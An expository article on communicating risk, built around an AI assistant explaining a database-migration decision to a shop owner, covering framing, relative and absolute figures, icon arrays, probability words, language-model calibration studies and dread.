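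An assistant could therefore promote the backup test by writing that it cuts the chance of ruin from 10 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, or promote immediate migration by writing that 99.9% of migrations keep every record. Farmer and colleagues mention that readers may take the frame as a recommendation, which is reasonable when the message comes from an adviser but risky if the adviser wants a particular answer. PIF, a British organisation that advises writers of health information, suggests giving both frames, such as "3 people out of 100 had a side effect and 97 did not". This works well for the risk of a single plan. The dentists' answers of 97 and 98 are a reason to state a plan's benefit as a difference, and not just as the number who come through unharmed.

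### Benefits in one measure and harms in another

Even if every figure is accurate, a writer can tilt a comparison by giving the benefits in relative terms and the harms in absolute terms. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* calls this mismatched reporting. In its example, a US task force reported that screening by sigmoidoscopy, an examination of the lower bowel, reduced the risk of death by 59%, and that the instrument perforated the bowel in about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 examinations. The first number looks much larger than the second, but a reader can't compare them without knowing how many unscreened people die of the disease being screened for.

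Reporting benefits and harms in different measures seems to be common. In a brief review of leading medical journals, *Improving depiction of benefits and harms* found this in one in three studies that reported both, though the results were preliminary. Cochrane objects more generally that relative values alone don't allow a fair comparison of benefits and harms.

For the shop owner, a mismatched argument for plan A would be "Migrating now saves 100% of the cost of the test and adds only 0.09 percentage points of risk." An equally slanted argument for plan B would be "For 0.2% of what you could lose, the test removes 90% of the danger." Both are arithmetically correct, but a fair statement uses the same measures for both plans and for both benefits and harms.

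### When a relative figure is useful

Relative figures are useful because they carry over from one group to another better than absolute ones do. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* cites evidence that relative effects are, on average, more consistent than absolute effects. Suppose the owner's old hardware gives her a baseline risk of 40 in 10,000 instead of 10 in 10,000. If the test still prevents nine losses in ten, her risk falls to 4 in 10,000, an absolute difference of 36 in 10,000. The "9 in 10,000" from other shops would then badly understate how much the test could help her.

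This is a good reason for the assistant to use the relative figure in its own calculation, but not to leave the multiplication to the owner. In the earlier study of patients that Farmer and colleagues cite, only 28% could work out the absolute benefit from a baseline and a relative change. The relative figure is also consistent only on average. A backup test that prevents most losses from faulty hardware may not help a shop whose main risk is a mistyped command, so the assistant should check for this before using the 90% figure.

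Another argument for relative figures is that they draw attention to a tiny risk that has multiplied. An owner may treat both 0.01% and 0.1% as practically zero, while "ten times as likely to destroy your business" makes her stop and think. Farmer and colleagues accept that a relative figure may suit a rare but severe harm that people can easily prevent, for example by wearing a seatbelt. The backup test only partly meets this condition, because it costs £4,000. If it cost £5, alarming the owner into buying it would do her little harm. The multiplier also doesn't show when a risk is too small to worry about, since a rise from 1 to 10 in 10 billion is still a tenfold increase.

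A relative figure can still make an effect seem larger when the absolute figures are given with it. Benda and colleagues report a highly credible finding that adding a relative reduction to a pair of percentages made a treatment seem more effective. *Communicating clinical trial outcomes* found that physicians also rated a treatment as more effective when shown the relative reduction, even when they were given the baseline. The assistant should therefore always give the two absolute risks and the difference between them. It should add the relative figure, after the absolute ones, only when the harm is severe and the owner might otherwise overlook a large proportional change.

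Even the layout of the absolute figures affects how worried people are. Benda and colleagues found moderate evidence that people worry less about a side effect when they read the baseline and the increase ("3 more in 100, on top of 10 in 100") than when they read the two totals ("13 in 100 against 10 in 100"). Nobody has shown which level of worry is right, so it seems safest to include both totals as well as the difference. For the shop owner, the statement could read:

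"Of every 10,000 migrations like this one, 10 permanently destroy all the shop's records if we migrate now, and 1 does if we test the backup first. The test prevents 9 of these losses, and 9,990 shops keep their records either way. Migrating now is ten times as likely to destroy your records, but the risk is small under both plans. The test costs £4,000."

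## Icon arrays and other pictures of risk

The shop owner has to imagine 10,000 migrations to judge a count such as 10 in 10,000. An icon array shows them, with one symbol per case and the failures in a different colour. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a review about explaining the risk of broken bones, describes the typical version as 100 human figures with some highlighted.

An icon array marks the cases that go wrong within a grid of all cases, so the reader sees both how many go wrong and how many don't. An array can also show several outcomes at once. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph*, a study about treatments for a blocked artery in the neck, used a separate grid of 100 icons for each treatment. Blue icons stood for people who neither died nor had a stroke, orange for those who survived a major stroke, and black for deaths.

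A picture can make the difference between two risks easier to notice. In *Too Worried to Judge*, a study of medical decisions, people rated risks of 20% and 33% differently when they saw icons, but equivalently when they read frequencies. The icons also seemed to have more emotional impact, so an array may change how a risk feels as well as how clearly a person sees its size.

### Designing the array

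The design choice with the best evidence is whether to draw everyone or only those affected. An affected-only array for permanent loss would have ten marks for plan A (migrate now) and one for plan B (test the backup first). The owner would see the tenfold difference immediately, but the array would not show that almost every migration keeps its records, which encourages denominator neglect. In their second article on single probabilities, Ancker and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence that affected-only arrays change how large a risk seems, but not that they change what people do or intend to do. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues report strong support for drawing the part and the whole together, which helps avoid inflating the risk.

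Affected-only arrays may also make the numbers harder to use. In two experiments by Stone and colleagues, people answered questions about a probability less well when a row of affected icons accompanied the count. Ancker and colleagues grade this evidence as weak, but it suggests that adding a poorly designed picture can make a risk harder to understand than giving no picture at all.

The writer can group the marked icons or scatter them. In three of four credible findings, people were better at picking out the largest or smallest risk when the marked icons were grouped, and the reviewers grade this evidence as moderate. Scattering appeals because nobody knows in advance which migrations will fail.

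Price, Carlock and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of icon arrays to communicate risk*, tested whether the arrangement of icons affects decisions. In each round of a game, students chose whether to try to defuse a bomb or pass. They won 10 points if they succeeded and lost points if the bomb exploded. The chance of an explosion ranged from 5% to 25%, and the researchers varied the loss so that trying was worth 5, 0 or −5 points on average, depending on the round. With a 5% chance of losing 90 points, for example, the average is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. A perfect player would try when the average was positive and pass when it was negative.

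In the first experiment, 88 students saw the chance of an explosion as either percentages or scattered arrays, and neither format clearly led to better scores or less risk-taking. The second experiment, with 113 students, added grouped arrays. Students who saw scattered arrays took fewer risks than the others, especially when the chance of an explosion was 20% or 25%. They took fewer good bets as well as fewer bad ones, and their scores were not significantly better. In the third experiment, 218 students saw each array for 1.2 seconds and gave higher estimates when the marks were scattered. Scattering therefore seems to make people cautious by making the risk look bigger, which is a poor reason for the owner to refuse a plan.

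Grouped arrays did not improve decisions either, which is a reason not to assume that pictures help. But the game was hard, with average scores close to zero, and no student saw an array and a percentage together. The smallest risk tested was also 50 times plan A's chance of permanent loss. Price and colleagues suggest that arrays might help more with probabilities below 1%, which they did not test.

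In their third experiment, students gave higher answers when asked for the probability of drawing a red jelly bean than when asked what percentage of the beans were red. The owner will also be thinking about a single event, her own migration, so she may overestimate the risk even with a good array.

There is strong evidence that people remember the numbers better when the icons are human figures rather than blocks. Nobody seems to have settled whether small drawings of shops would work as well. In two experiments by McDowell and colleagues, people were better at finding the option with the higher probability when outcomes were shown in separate arrays than when one array combined several, although they recalled the numbers equally well. The assistant should therefore show permanent loss in its own pair of arrays, one for each plan, with the same number of icons in both.

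Icon arrays should appear with their counts printed beside them. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that adding graphics to numbers helps people calculate differences. Arrays may also help people pick the larger of two risks, though that evidence is weak. The evidence is mixed on whether arrays help people find or remember a single figure. Of the five credible findings, two showed that arrays helped, two showed no difference and one showed reduced recall.

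### Bar charts and pie charts

A bar chart shows each probability as a length, and a pie chart as a slice. The table compares these charts with grouped icon arrays, using the moderately and highly credible findings in Ancker and colleagues' review.

| Reading task | Bar chart | Pie chart | Grouped icon array |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find or remember one figure | Slightly better than other graphics in one study, worse than icon arrays in another | Worse than a table of percentages in one study, no different from percentages in another | Results conflict |
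| Pick the larger or smaller risk | Among the best in some studies, no different in others | Among the worst in some studies, no different in others | Among the best in some studies, no different in others |
| Calculate | Vertical bars better than numbers in one study, horizontal bars worse | Worse than numbers in the same study | About the same as numbers in the same study |

Vertical bars are a reasonable choice for comparing risks, and there is little reason to use a pie chart. A plain table of counts is also a strong option. In a study by van Weert and colleagues, people answered the most questions correctly with a table, followed by bar charts. Hawley and colleagues also found that a table was best for reading how many people were affected, though it was worse for seeing the differences between options.

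The axis of a bar chart can mislead. In one experiment by Okan and colleagues, people were worse at picking the largest and smallest values when the vertical axis started at 400 instead of zero. The top of the axis matters too. If it stops at 10 in 10,000, plan A's bar fills the chart and the 9,990 safe migrations are left out, much as they are in an affected-only array.

### Animated and interactive graphics

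An AI assistant could easily build the owner an animation or a clickable chart, but there is no strong evidence that either would help. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* found 181 studies of graphics for health probabilities, but only 24 used animation or interaction. Some of these simulated experience, for example with a slide show of people with and without a condition. Others moved icons around to show randomness, highlighted one group of icons at a time, or asked people to draw the graph themselves.

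None of these approaches reliably improved understanding, perceptions of risk or health behaviour compared with a static picture. In one study, people performed worse with animated arrays and preferred static ones. In another, people who had to draw a graph were worse at choosing the best treatment. Some animations did better than numbers alone, but a static picture might have done so too. Researchers may not yet have tested the best designs.

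Simulated experience can also mislead people about rare catastrophes. If each slide showed one migration under plan A, the owner would have to watch about 693 slides to have an even chance of seeing a permanent loss. Most people would stop long before that and might conclude that permanent losses never happen.

### Pictures of very small probabilities

Static pictures run into trouble with rare events as well. On a bar chart 20 centimetres high, with an axis from 0 to 100%, plan A's chance of permanent loss is a fifth of a millimetre tall. Plan B's is a tenth of that. In an icon array, the smallest risk that the assistant can show depends on the number of icons:

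| Size of grid | Permanent losses, plan A | Permanent losses, plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 icons | 0.1 icons | 0.01 icons |
| 1,000 icons | 1 icon | 0.1 icons |
| 10,000 icons | 10 icons | 1 icon |

Rounding makes the smaller grids misleading. With 100 icons, plan A becomes 92 clean migrations, 7 short outages and 1 long one, so the grid omits the permanent loss that would close the business. With 1,000 icons, plan A has one permanent loss and plan B has none, which wrongly suggests that the backup test removes the risk. If the assistant marks one icon for plan B anyway, the two plans appear equally likely to cause a permanent loss.

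**A very large grid.** A grid of 100 rows by 100 columns shows both risks accurately. It leaves less than 2 millimetres for each icon on a sheet of A4 paper and well under 1 millimetre on a phone, so the icons have to be dots and lose the advantage of human figures. The owner might miss plan B's single mark, though the difficulty of finding it gives her some sense of how rare the loss is. The nearest evidence comes from Dolan and colleagues, who used a 500-icon array. People were no better at picking the larger risk from it than from a list of counts, a bar chart or a number line. But that array had only a twentieth of the icons needed here, and the result doesn't show whether a huge grid gives people the right sense of a tiny risk. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* cites conflicting research on graphs in general. In some of it, graphs increased people's overestimation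 of low probabilities, and in some they reduced it.

The assistant could draw the full grid and enlarge the part that contains the marks. If it groups the marks, all ten of plan A's losses fall in one row of 100, and the enlarged row looks like a risk of 10 in 100. A reader who overlooks the small grid beside it would overestimate the risk a hundredfold.

The evidence on magnification is indirect. Walker, Stange and colleagues (2019), in *Graphical Depiction of Statistical Information Improves Gambling-Related Judgments*, asked people to choose between lottery scratch cards that returned 67.89%, 68.14% or 68.39% of the money bet. People who saw these percentages preferred the card with the most unclaimed prizes, although it had the lowest return. A second group saw one, three or five stars instead of the percentages and preferred the card with the highest return. They said they would buy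 an average of 2.68 of those cards, compared with 1.66 of the lowest-return card.

The stars led people to the better card, but they also made a gap of half a percentage point look like a fivefold difference, even though the researchers had told people the true range. Stars already suggest quality, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from stretching the scale. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on a caption to correct a picture that exaggerates a difference.

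On a logarithmic scale, which risk ladders often use, each equal step multiplies the probability by ten. A line from 1 in 10,000 to certainty has four steps, with plan B at the start and plan A one step along. Both are easy to see, and the line has room for the outages too. But plan A's short outages, at 7%, sit about 71% of the way to certainty, so someone who reads the line as an ordinary linear scale will think they are more likely than not. Dolan and colleagues' number line was logarithmic, and people picked the larger risk from it as well as they did from the other formats. This doesn't show that people can judge how large each risk is, because ranking risks is the task that such a scale distorts least.

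Giving the counts without a picture is probably the best default for permanent loss. The counts are accurate at any size, and the mixed results for recall suggest that leaving out the array often does little harm. The owner loses some help with comparing the plans, but the assistant can partly make up for this by stating the difference. If she has a large screen or a printer, a pair of 10,000-dot grids is a reasonable addition. If the assistant uses a smaller array for the outages, it should say directly beneath it that permanent loss is too rare to appear there, and give the counts.

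### When the assistant can send only text

Many requests for approval will reach the owner as a text message, where pictures are impossible. The assistant can still arrange the numbers so that she can find them. There is weak evidence that people identify figures more easily in a table than in a paragraph: two of three credible findings favoured the table or a similar fact box, and one showed no difference. If the message can't display a table, short lines in the same order should do much the same job:

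Out of 10,000 migrations done now, 10 permanently lose all records and 9,990 keep them. If the backup is tested first, 1 permanently loses all records and 9,999 keep them, so the test prevents 9 losses.

These lines give the part and the whole, as a full icon array would. The assistant shouldn't imitate the array with typed symbols. A row of ten crosses above a single cross would show only the affected shops, and a full grid would need 10,000 characters, which a phone would break into uneven lines. The assistant could instead ask the owner to imagine a town of 100 streets with 100 shops on each. Ten of those shops would lose their records if everyone migrated now, and one would if everyone tested first. That image is accurate, but whether it works better than the bare counts is an open question.

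## Probability words such as "unlikely"

To keep the message as short as possible, the assistant could leave out the counts and tell the owner that permanent loss is "unlikely". Words and phrases such as "unlikely", "rare", "possible" and "a small chance" are called verbal probability terms.

Rosen, Chang and colleagues (2023) note in *Association between Risk Communication Format and Perceived Risk of Adverse Events* that probability words are short, fit easily into conversation, and suit people who struggle with numbers. A figure can also suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Dhami and Mandel add in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that words let a speaker save face, presumably because an adviser who only said "unlikely" is hard to prove wrong.

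That last advantage helps the adviser, not the person who has to decide. People who receive risk information tend to prefer numbers, while those who provide it are more reluctant to give them. This mismatch is known as the communication mode preference paradox (Ebert, Miller and colleagues, 2025, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*). A reader has to turn a probability word back into a rough chance before she can weigh it, and readers assign very different chances to the same word.

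### One word, many numbers

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collects the average probabilities that people assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies. The participants were mainly students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies, and Mosteller and Youtz thought this might make it practical to give the words official meanings. The main exception was "possible", which some people take to mean a chance close to zero and others a chance close to 50%.

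Their averages also show that words describe very small chances poorly. "Impossible" and "never" averaged about 1%, which is ten times plan A's 0.1% chance of permanent loss. Adding "very" moves an expression roughly halfway to the end of the scale, so a reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 16% will take "very unlikely" to mean about 8%. By that rule, the assistant would have to put "very" before "unlikely" seven times to convey about 0.1%.

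Individuals can disagree widely about what a probability word means even when the averages for different groups agree. Ebert and colleagues asked several hundred users of Scottish avalanche forecasts what the forecasts meant by "triggering is possible", "likely" and "very likely". The average answers were 35, 59 and 79 on a scale from 0 to 100, but individual answers covered almost the whole scale, and some users put "very likely" below 10.

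The professional forecasters did not agree much more closely with one another. Nineteen of Scotland's 24 forecasters answered, and their figures for "likely" ranged from 8 to 64 avalanches per 100 slopes. If a forecaster uses the word to mean 8 and a skier takes it to mean 60, both can believe they have understood each other. Ebert and colleagues call this an "illusion of communication", a phrase from earlier research.

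The form of the question also affected the answers. The researchers randomly assigned the forecast users to answer with a percentage chance, a degree of certainty, or a number of avalanches out of 100 slopes. Of those who counted slopes, 54% put "likely" at 50 or lower, compared with 18% of those who gave percentages and 16% of those who gave degrees of certainty. Counting slopes may have made people think about how rare avalanches are. A table that lists "likely" as 60% does not give a fixed definition of the word, since a different question would have produced a different table.

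### How patients read "common" and "rare"

The most thorough tests of probability words come from medicine leaflets. In 1998 the European Commission recommended five terms for the frequency of side effects: "very common" (at least 10% of patients), "common" (1% to 10%), "uncommon" (0.1% to 1%), "rare" (0.01% to 0.1%) and "very rare" (below 0.01%). *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (Berry, Raynor and Knapp, 2002) reports four studies of more than 750 people, who greatly overestimated the risks when they read these words.

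The same researchers then turned to people who were actually taking a medicine. For *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients* (Knapp, Raynor and Berry, 2004), they recruited 120 adults who were on statins after a heart attack or heart surgery, and gave them side-effect information in either words or numbers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, report the average estimates:

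| Word in the leaflet | Official meaning | Estimate from the word | Estimate from the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1% to 10% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 18.0% | 2.1% |

Patients who saw the number for a rare effect overestimated its likelihood less, but their average estimate was still more than 20 times the top of the official band.

*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials of this kind. People who read words gave estimates about 35 percentage points higher than people who read numbers for "common" effects, and about 10 points higher for "rare" ones. People who read numbers were also more satisfied with the information and more willing to take the medicine. Two groups of British researchers ran all ten trials between them, and in all but one the participants only imagined being ill, so the size of the effect in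 ordinary patients is less certain than its direction.

Rosen and colleagues found the same thing in a survey of 939 American adults who were not fully vaccinated against COVID-19. Half read about side-effect risks in official words and half in official numbers, and everyone estimated their own risk. The word "common" covered headache (41%), fatigue (47%) and fever (8%). People who read it put all three between 41% and 50%, which was close for headache and fatigue but far too high for fever. Those who read the 8% figure put fever at 15%.

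The result for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, is closer to the shop owner's problem. The risk was described either as "rare" or as 0.001205%, about 1 in 83,000. People who read the word gave a median estimate of 2%, while those who read the number gave a median of 0.001%. The middle half of estimates from people who read the word ranged from 0.1% to 15%, a 150-fold difference.

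An error of this size would matter more to the owner than anything else in the request. If she read "rare" as 18%, as statin patients did, she would expect plan A's permanent losses to cost £360,000 on average, when the true figure is £2,000. If the assistant used "rare" for both plans, she would be badly frightened but see no reason to pay for the test, because both plans would sound equally risky.

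### Severity, base rates and direction

Readers also interpret a probability word differently depending on what it describes. The severity of the outcome is one influence, although the direction of its effect is unclear. Earlier research generally found higher estimates for mild side effects than for severe ones. *How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples' side-effect expectations?* (Webster, Weinman and Rubin, 2017) surveyed 1,003 English adults, some of whom were told that a new drug could cause dizziness and others that it could cause kidney failure. Severity made a significant difference for only one of the five EU words, "rare", where expectations were higher for kidney failure. Because the direction of the effect differs between studies, an assistant can't correct for it.

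The number people attach to a probability word also depends on the base rate, which is how often such events normally happen. Ebert and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people give "likely" a lower number when the event is uncommon and potentially severe. This may explain why 10 of the 19 forecasters put a "likely" avalanche at 50% or less. They know that very few slopes avalanche when someone crosses them, so 10% already seems high. An expert and a novice can therefore interpret the same word differently because one knows more about the subject. An assistant that has worked through thousands of failure reports is in the forecaster's position, but the owner doesn't know how often databases fail and so has no base rate to adjust by.

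Probability words also direct attention toward or away from an outcome. "There is a chance that the migration will destroy your records" draws attention to the loss, while "It is doubtful that the migration will destroy your records" draws attention to the records surviving. Both can describe the same probability, but the first sounds like advice to wait and the second like advice to go ahead. According to Dhami and Mandel, this directionality means that probability words convey more than uncertainty and can implicitly influence what the receiver thinks and does. Even a writer who avoids slanted statistics can unknowingly include a recommendation in the request this way. A bare "10 in 10,000" is less slanted in either direction.

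"Possible" causes another problem when it describes an amount. *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2013) found that people tend to associate "possible" with the highest value and "certain" with the lowest. If the assistant writes that "a loss of £60,000 is possible", the owner may reasonably conclude that £60,000 is the most she could lose, when the true worst case is £2 million.

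### Scales that fix the meaning

Several organisations have tried to solve these problems by tying each word to a range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for a chance of 90% to 100%, "unlikely" for 0% to 33% and "exceptionally unlikely" for 0% to 1%. In the US intelligence agencies' standard, "very likely" means 80% to 95% and "unlikely" means 20% to 45%. The European Commission's words for side effects form a third scale.

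Such a scale makes writers consistent with each other, which helps when many analysts contribute to one report. But readers don't know the definitions, and the scales conflict. The table applies the narrowest matching term from each main list to the shop owner's outcomes.

| Outcome | Chance | Climate panel | US intelligence | EU medicine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean migration, plan A | 92% | Very likely | Very likely | Very common |
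| Short outage, plan A | 7% | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Common |
| Long outage, plan A | 0.9% | Exceptionally unlikely | Below the lowest band | Uncommon |
| Permanent loss, plan A | 0.1% | Exceptionally unlikely | Below the lowest band | Uncommon |
| Permanent loss, plan B | 0.01% | Exceptionally unlikely | Below the lowest band | Rare |

A short outage is "very unlikely" on two of these scales and "common" on the third. The climate panel's lowest term covers both plans' chances of permanent loss, so it hides the tenfold difference that the owner would be paying for. The intelligence scale starts at 1%, so it has no word for either chance. The EU scale gives the two chances different words, but only because each is exactly on the edge of a band. It also gives plan A's permanent loss the same word as a long outage, which is nine times as likely. Leaflets now often define "rare" as "up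 to 1 in 1,000", and by that definition plan A's loss could be "rare" too.

The official meanings also differ from the ones people would choose. *Risk communication in clinical trials* describes an experiment in which participants matched the EU words to frequencies. For 1 in 200, officially "uncommon", 45% chose "common" and only 29% chose "uncommon". For 1 in 4,000, officially "rare", the most popular choice was "uncommon". Applying "common" to 0.5% is odd when people read the word as about 34%, but the participants here had to spread five words over frequencies as low as 1 in 20,000. People seem to fit the words to the set of risks in front of them, so a scale that suits one list of outcomes can mislead them about another.

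### Printing the range beside the word

Writers can reduce misunderstanding by putting the numerical range next to the probability word. In a 2014 study, David Budescu and colleagues tested this in 24 countries with sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Readers took the probability words to mean chances closer to 50% than the panel intended. When the sentence included the numerical range, their interpretations moved closer to the official ones and they distinguished better between the terms.

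A numeric range helps readers most when it appears in the text itself. In an experiment with the US intelligence terms, readers' interpretations matched the standard 66% of the time on average when the range was in brackets in the text, compared with 32% when they saw no range. Showing the range in a pop-up when readers moved the mouse over the word did not substantially improve their interpretations. A definition at the end of a message or behind a link would probably work no better than the pop-up.

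Even with the range in brackets, about a third of the interpretations fell outside it. Dhami and Mandel point out that the range also doesn't make the word precise, because the chance could lie anywhere within a wide band. A reader who sees "exceptionally unlikely (0–1%)" may also take 0–1% as the assistant's uncertainty about this migration, when it only defines the phrase. If the assistant's estimate is uncertain, that uncertainty needs a separate range.

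These experiments compared a word plus a range with a word alone. They don't show whether an assistant that already has a number should add a word to it, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. Yang and colleagues describe a trial in which 339 people read about the side effects of paclitaxel, a cancer drug. Those who saw a word with the numerical range gave higher estimates for every side effect than those who saw the range alone, and four of the differences were significant. Büchter and colleagues found signs in one trial that a word weakens the effect of the number beside it, although they looked for this only after seeing the data.

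Webster and colleagues also used the combined format. When they described a side effect as "common" and explained that it may affect up to 1 in 10 people, 45% of respondents still thought they were likely or very likely to get it. No group in their survey saw the number alone, so we can't tell how much of this was due to the word. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* found only two studies that compared the combined format with numbers, one with mixed results and one with no effect. Adding a word sometimes raises the perceived risk and sometimes makes no difference. None of these studies found that adding a word made readers more accurate than the number alone.

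### How language models use these words

A language model learned the word "unlikely" from text, and it could have acquired the meaning people give it, a different one, or no stable meaning. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions, ten times per expression, and compared the results with Mosteller and Youtz's averages.

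As a group, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and gave almost exactly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other expressions, the models' numbers were generally higher. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37. The numbers also varied most for this word, both among models and among people. The gap between models and people looked slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones such as "likely", but the difference was about two points and the researchers regard it as only suggestive.

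If a model also chooses its words by these higher numbers, its readers will tend to infer a lower chance than the model estimated, and a warning that data loss is "unlikely" will reassure them too much. In the studies of medicine leaflets, words made people overestimate, but those studies compared readers' estimates with official bands set far below ordinary usage, while Petridis and colleagues compared models with ordinary usage itself. An assistant that used the words as the EU defines them would probably frighten its readers, and one that used them as models usually do might slightly reassure them.

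The researchers then tested whether each model used probability words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and in a separate query asked what number that word meant. The best model, GPT-5.5, returned numbers that differed from the originals by an average of 4.5 points. Four models, all small, did worse than if they had answered 50 every time. For one of these, Mistral-7B, the returned numbers were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

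An average error of 4.5 percentage points is respectable for a chance of 40%, but it makes an estimate of a tail risk useless. It is 45 times plan A's 0.1% chance of permanent loss. The models could answer only in whole numbers, so the test could not represent 0.1%.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how nine models, most of them small, choose a word for a probability they have been given, as the shop owner's assistant would have to do. Each model received sets of 100 simulated estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12 for the chance of a flood. For each set, it had to pick one of seven likelihood terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven terms for how certain the estimate was.

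Most models were consistent and usually picked the same word when they saw the same numbers again. But many were poorly calibrated, and a consistent model can give the same wrong word every time. The calibration score ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether a model used stronger words for higher probabilities, with a penalty for leaving words unused. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and two versions of Qwen3 scored 0.78 and 0.70. The researchers judged the rest to be miscalibrated. All the models tended to overstate the likelihood relative to published ranges, although GPT-5.4 did so only slightly.

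Every model did worse at describing uncertainty. None scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. They used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" whether the estimates were tightly grouped or widely spread. An assistant might therefore call its estimate "somewhat certain" whether it came from 50,000 past migrations or from 50. GPT-5.4's low score depends partly on how uncertainty is defined, since it rose to 0.57 when the researchers measured uncertainty by the spread of the estimates instead. Giving the models the summary figures did not help, which suggests that the difficulty lies in choosing the words.

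GPT-5.4's result on likelihood shows that this part of the problem is not inherent in language models, and later models may do as well or better. But the experiment tested no probability below 5%, which is 50 times plan A's chance of permanent loss, so the high score is evidence about ordinary risks but not about rare catastrophes.

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a table of what people mean by 115 phrases and used it to score how sure models sounded about their own answers. The scores usually helped predict whether an answer was right, but GPT-4o's were worse than guessing on one set of mathematics problems. Models also attached less uncertainty to "possible" than people do, which fits the high value that Petridis and colleagues found for it.

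*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a way to train models to match their hedging words to their confidence, using the average meanings people give to 35 expressions. This training could make a model use these words as the average reader understands them. However, readers differ much more from one another, and training the model can't remove that difference. Some readers take "possible" to mean a chance of nearly zero and others take it to mean even odds, so no single meaning suits both.

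### When a word may accompany a number

*Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* (2024), a systematic review, recommends that doctors give probability terms together with their numerical ranges. This is sound advice for anyone who has to use the terms. An assistant that has a number doesn't have to use them, and it should never give a term without the number.

A sensible rule is to give the number first, and to add a word only if the owner would make the same decision at any probability that readers commonly attach to that word. "Of every 10,000 migrations like this one, 9,200 go cleanly, so a clean migration is very likely" follows this rule. The owner may take "very likely" to mean 85% or 95%, but the difference has little effect on her decision, because the outages and the permanent loss have their own counts.

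"Rare" fails for the permanent loss. At the 2% that was the median reading in the vaccine survey, plan A's permanent losses would cost £40,000 on average, and almost any owner would pay £4,000 to avoid most of that. At the true 0.1% they cost £2,000, and she has a real choice to make. Tail risks will nearly always fail in this way, since their harms are so large that a small misreading of the chance changes the decision. For the permanent loss the assistant should therefore give the counts and leave out the probability word. (A phrase that sums up what the counts amount to, such as "small under both plans", has a different purpose, and it too should come only after the numbers.)

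When an organisation requires a standard probability term, the assistant should use the same scale for every outcome and both plans, and define the term in the sentence where it appears: "10 in 10,000, which is 'uncommon' on the EU scale (from 10 to just under 100 in 10,000)".

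## Dread, affect and the neglect of probability

A count such as "10 in 10,000" helps keep the shop owner from misreading the chance of permanent loss, but she can still give that chance the wrong weight. The thought of losing every record may frighten her so much that she hardly considers the probability. Or she may ignore the risk because she assumes something so rare won't happen to her. Wording that prevents one error can easily encourage the other.

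### Dreaded and unknown risks

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked students, members of the League of Women Voters and others to rate how risky each of 30 hazards was and to describe each one on scales such as voluntary or involuntary and familiar or unfamiliar. Studying how people perceive risk by having them rate many hazards on the same scales is called the psychometric approach.

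Many of the ratings rose and fell together, and Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) describes two main factors behind them. Dread risk is high when people see a hazard as terrifying, uncontrollable, fatal, potentially catastrophic and unfair to those it endangers. Unknown risk is high when the hazard is new, invisible or poorly understood, or when its harm is delayed.

People rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic. They saw X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more voluntary, more familiar and less dreaded. Across the 30 hazards, people's judgements of risk closely followed how much they dreaded a hazard and how likely they thought an accident was to kill. A new set of ratings in 1987 gave similar results. These are correlations, so they can't show whether dread makes a hazard seem risky or people dread a hazard because they already think it risky.

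The shop's migration would probably score high on both factors, even though nobody would die. The owner can't control it once it starts, it could destroy everything at once, and the damage might go unnoticed for weeks. This is a guess, since the hazards Slovic studied mostly threatened life and health.

### The affect heuristic and the price of a shock

Slovic and others later proposed that people use an affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which they judge a risk partly by how good or bad its source makes them feel. For example, people who like a technology tend to think its benefits are large and its risks are small. An assistant that opens its request by praising the new database could therefore make the danger seem smaller without changing any figures.

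Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, argue that emotional reactions to a risk often diverge from a person's considered view of it. The best-known evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). In one of its experiments, people imagined a study in which they might receive a short, painful but harmless electric shock, or might lose $20. They then said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Each person saw only one outcome and one probability. The median answers were:

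| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The price of avoiding the cash loss rose 18-fold between the two probabilities, but the price of avoiding the shock rose by less than half. Rottenstreich and Hsee attribute this difference to emotion, arguing that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people respond sharply to the step from impossible to possible but only weakly to intermediate changes in probability.

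People can work out roughly what a 1% chance of losing $20 is worth, but a shock has no price to multiply by its probability. This difference may also explain some of the gap. If so, the owner should find it easier to respond to the probability when the request states the loss in money, here about £2 million.

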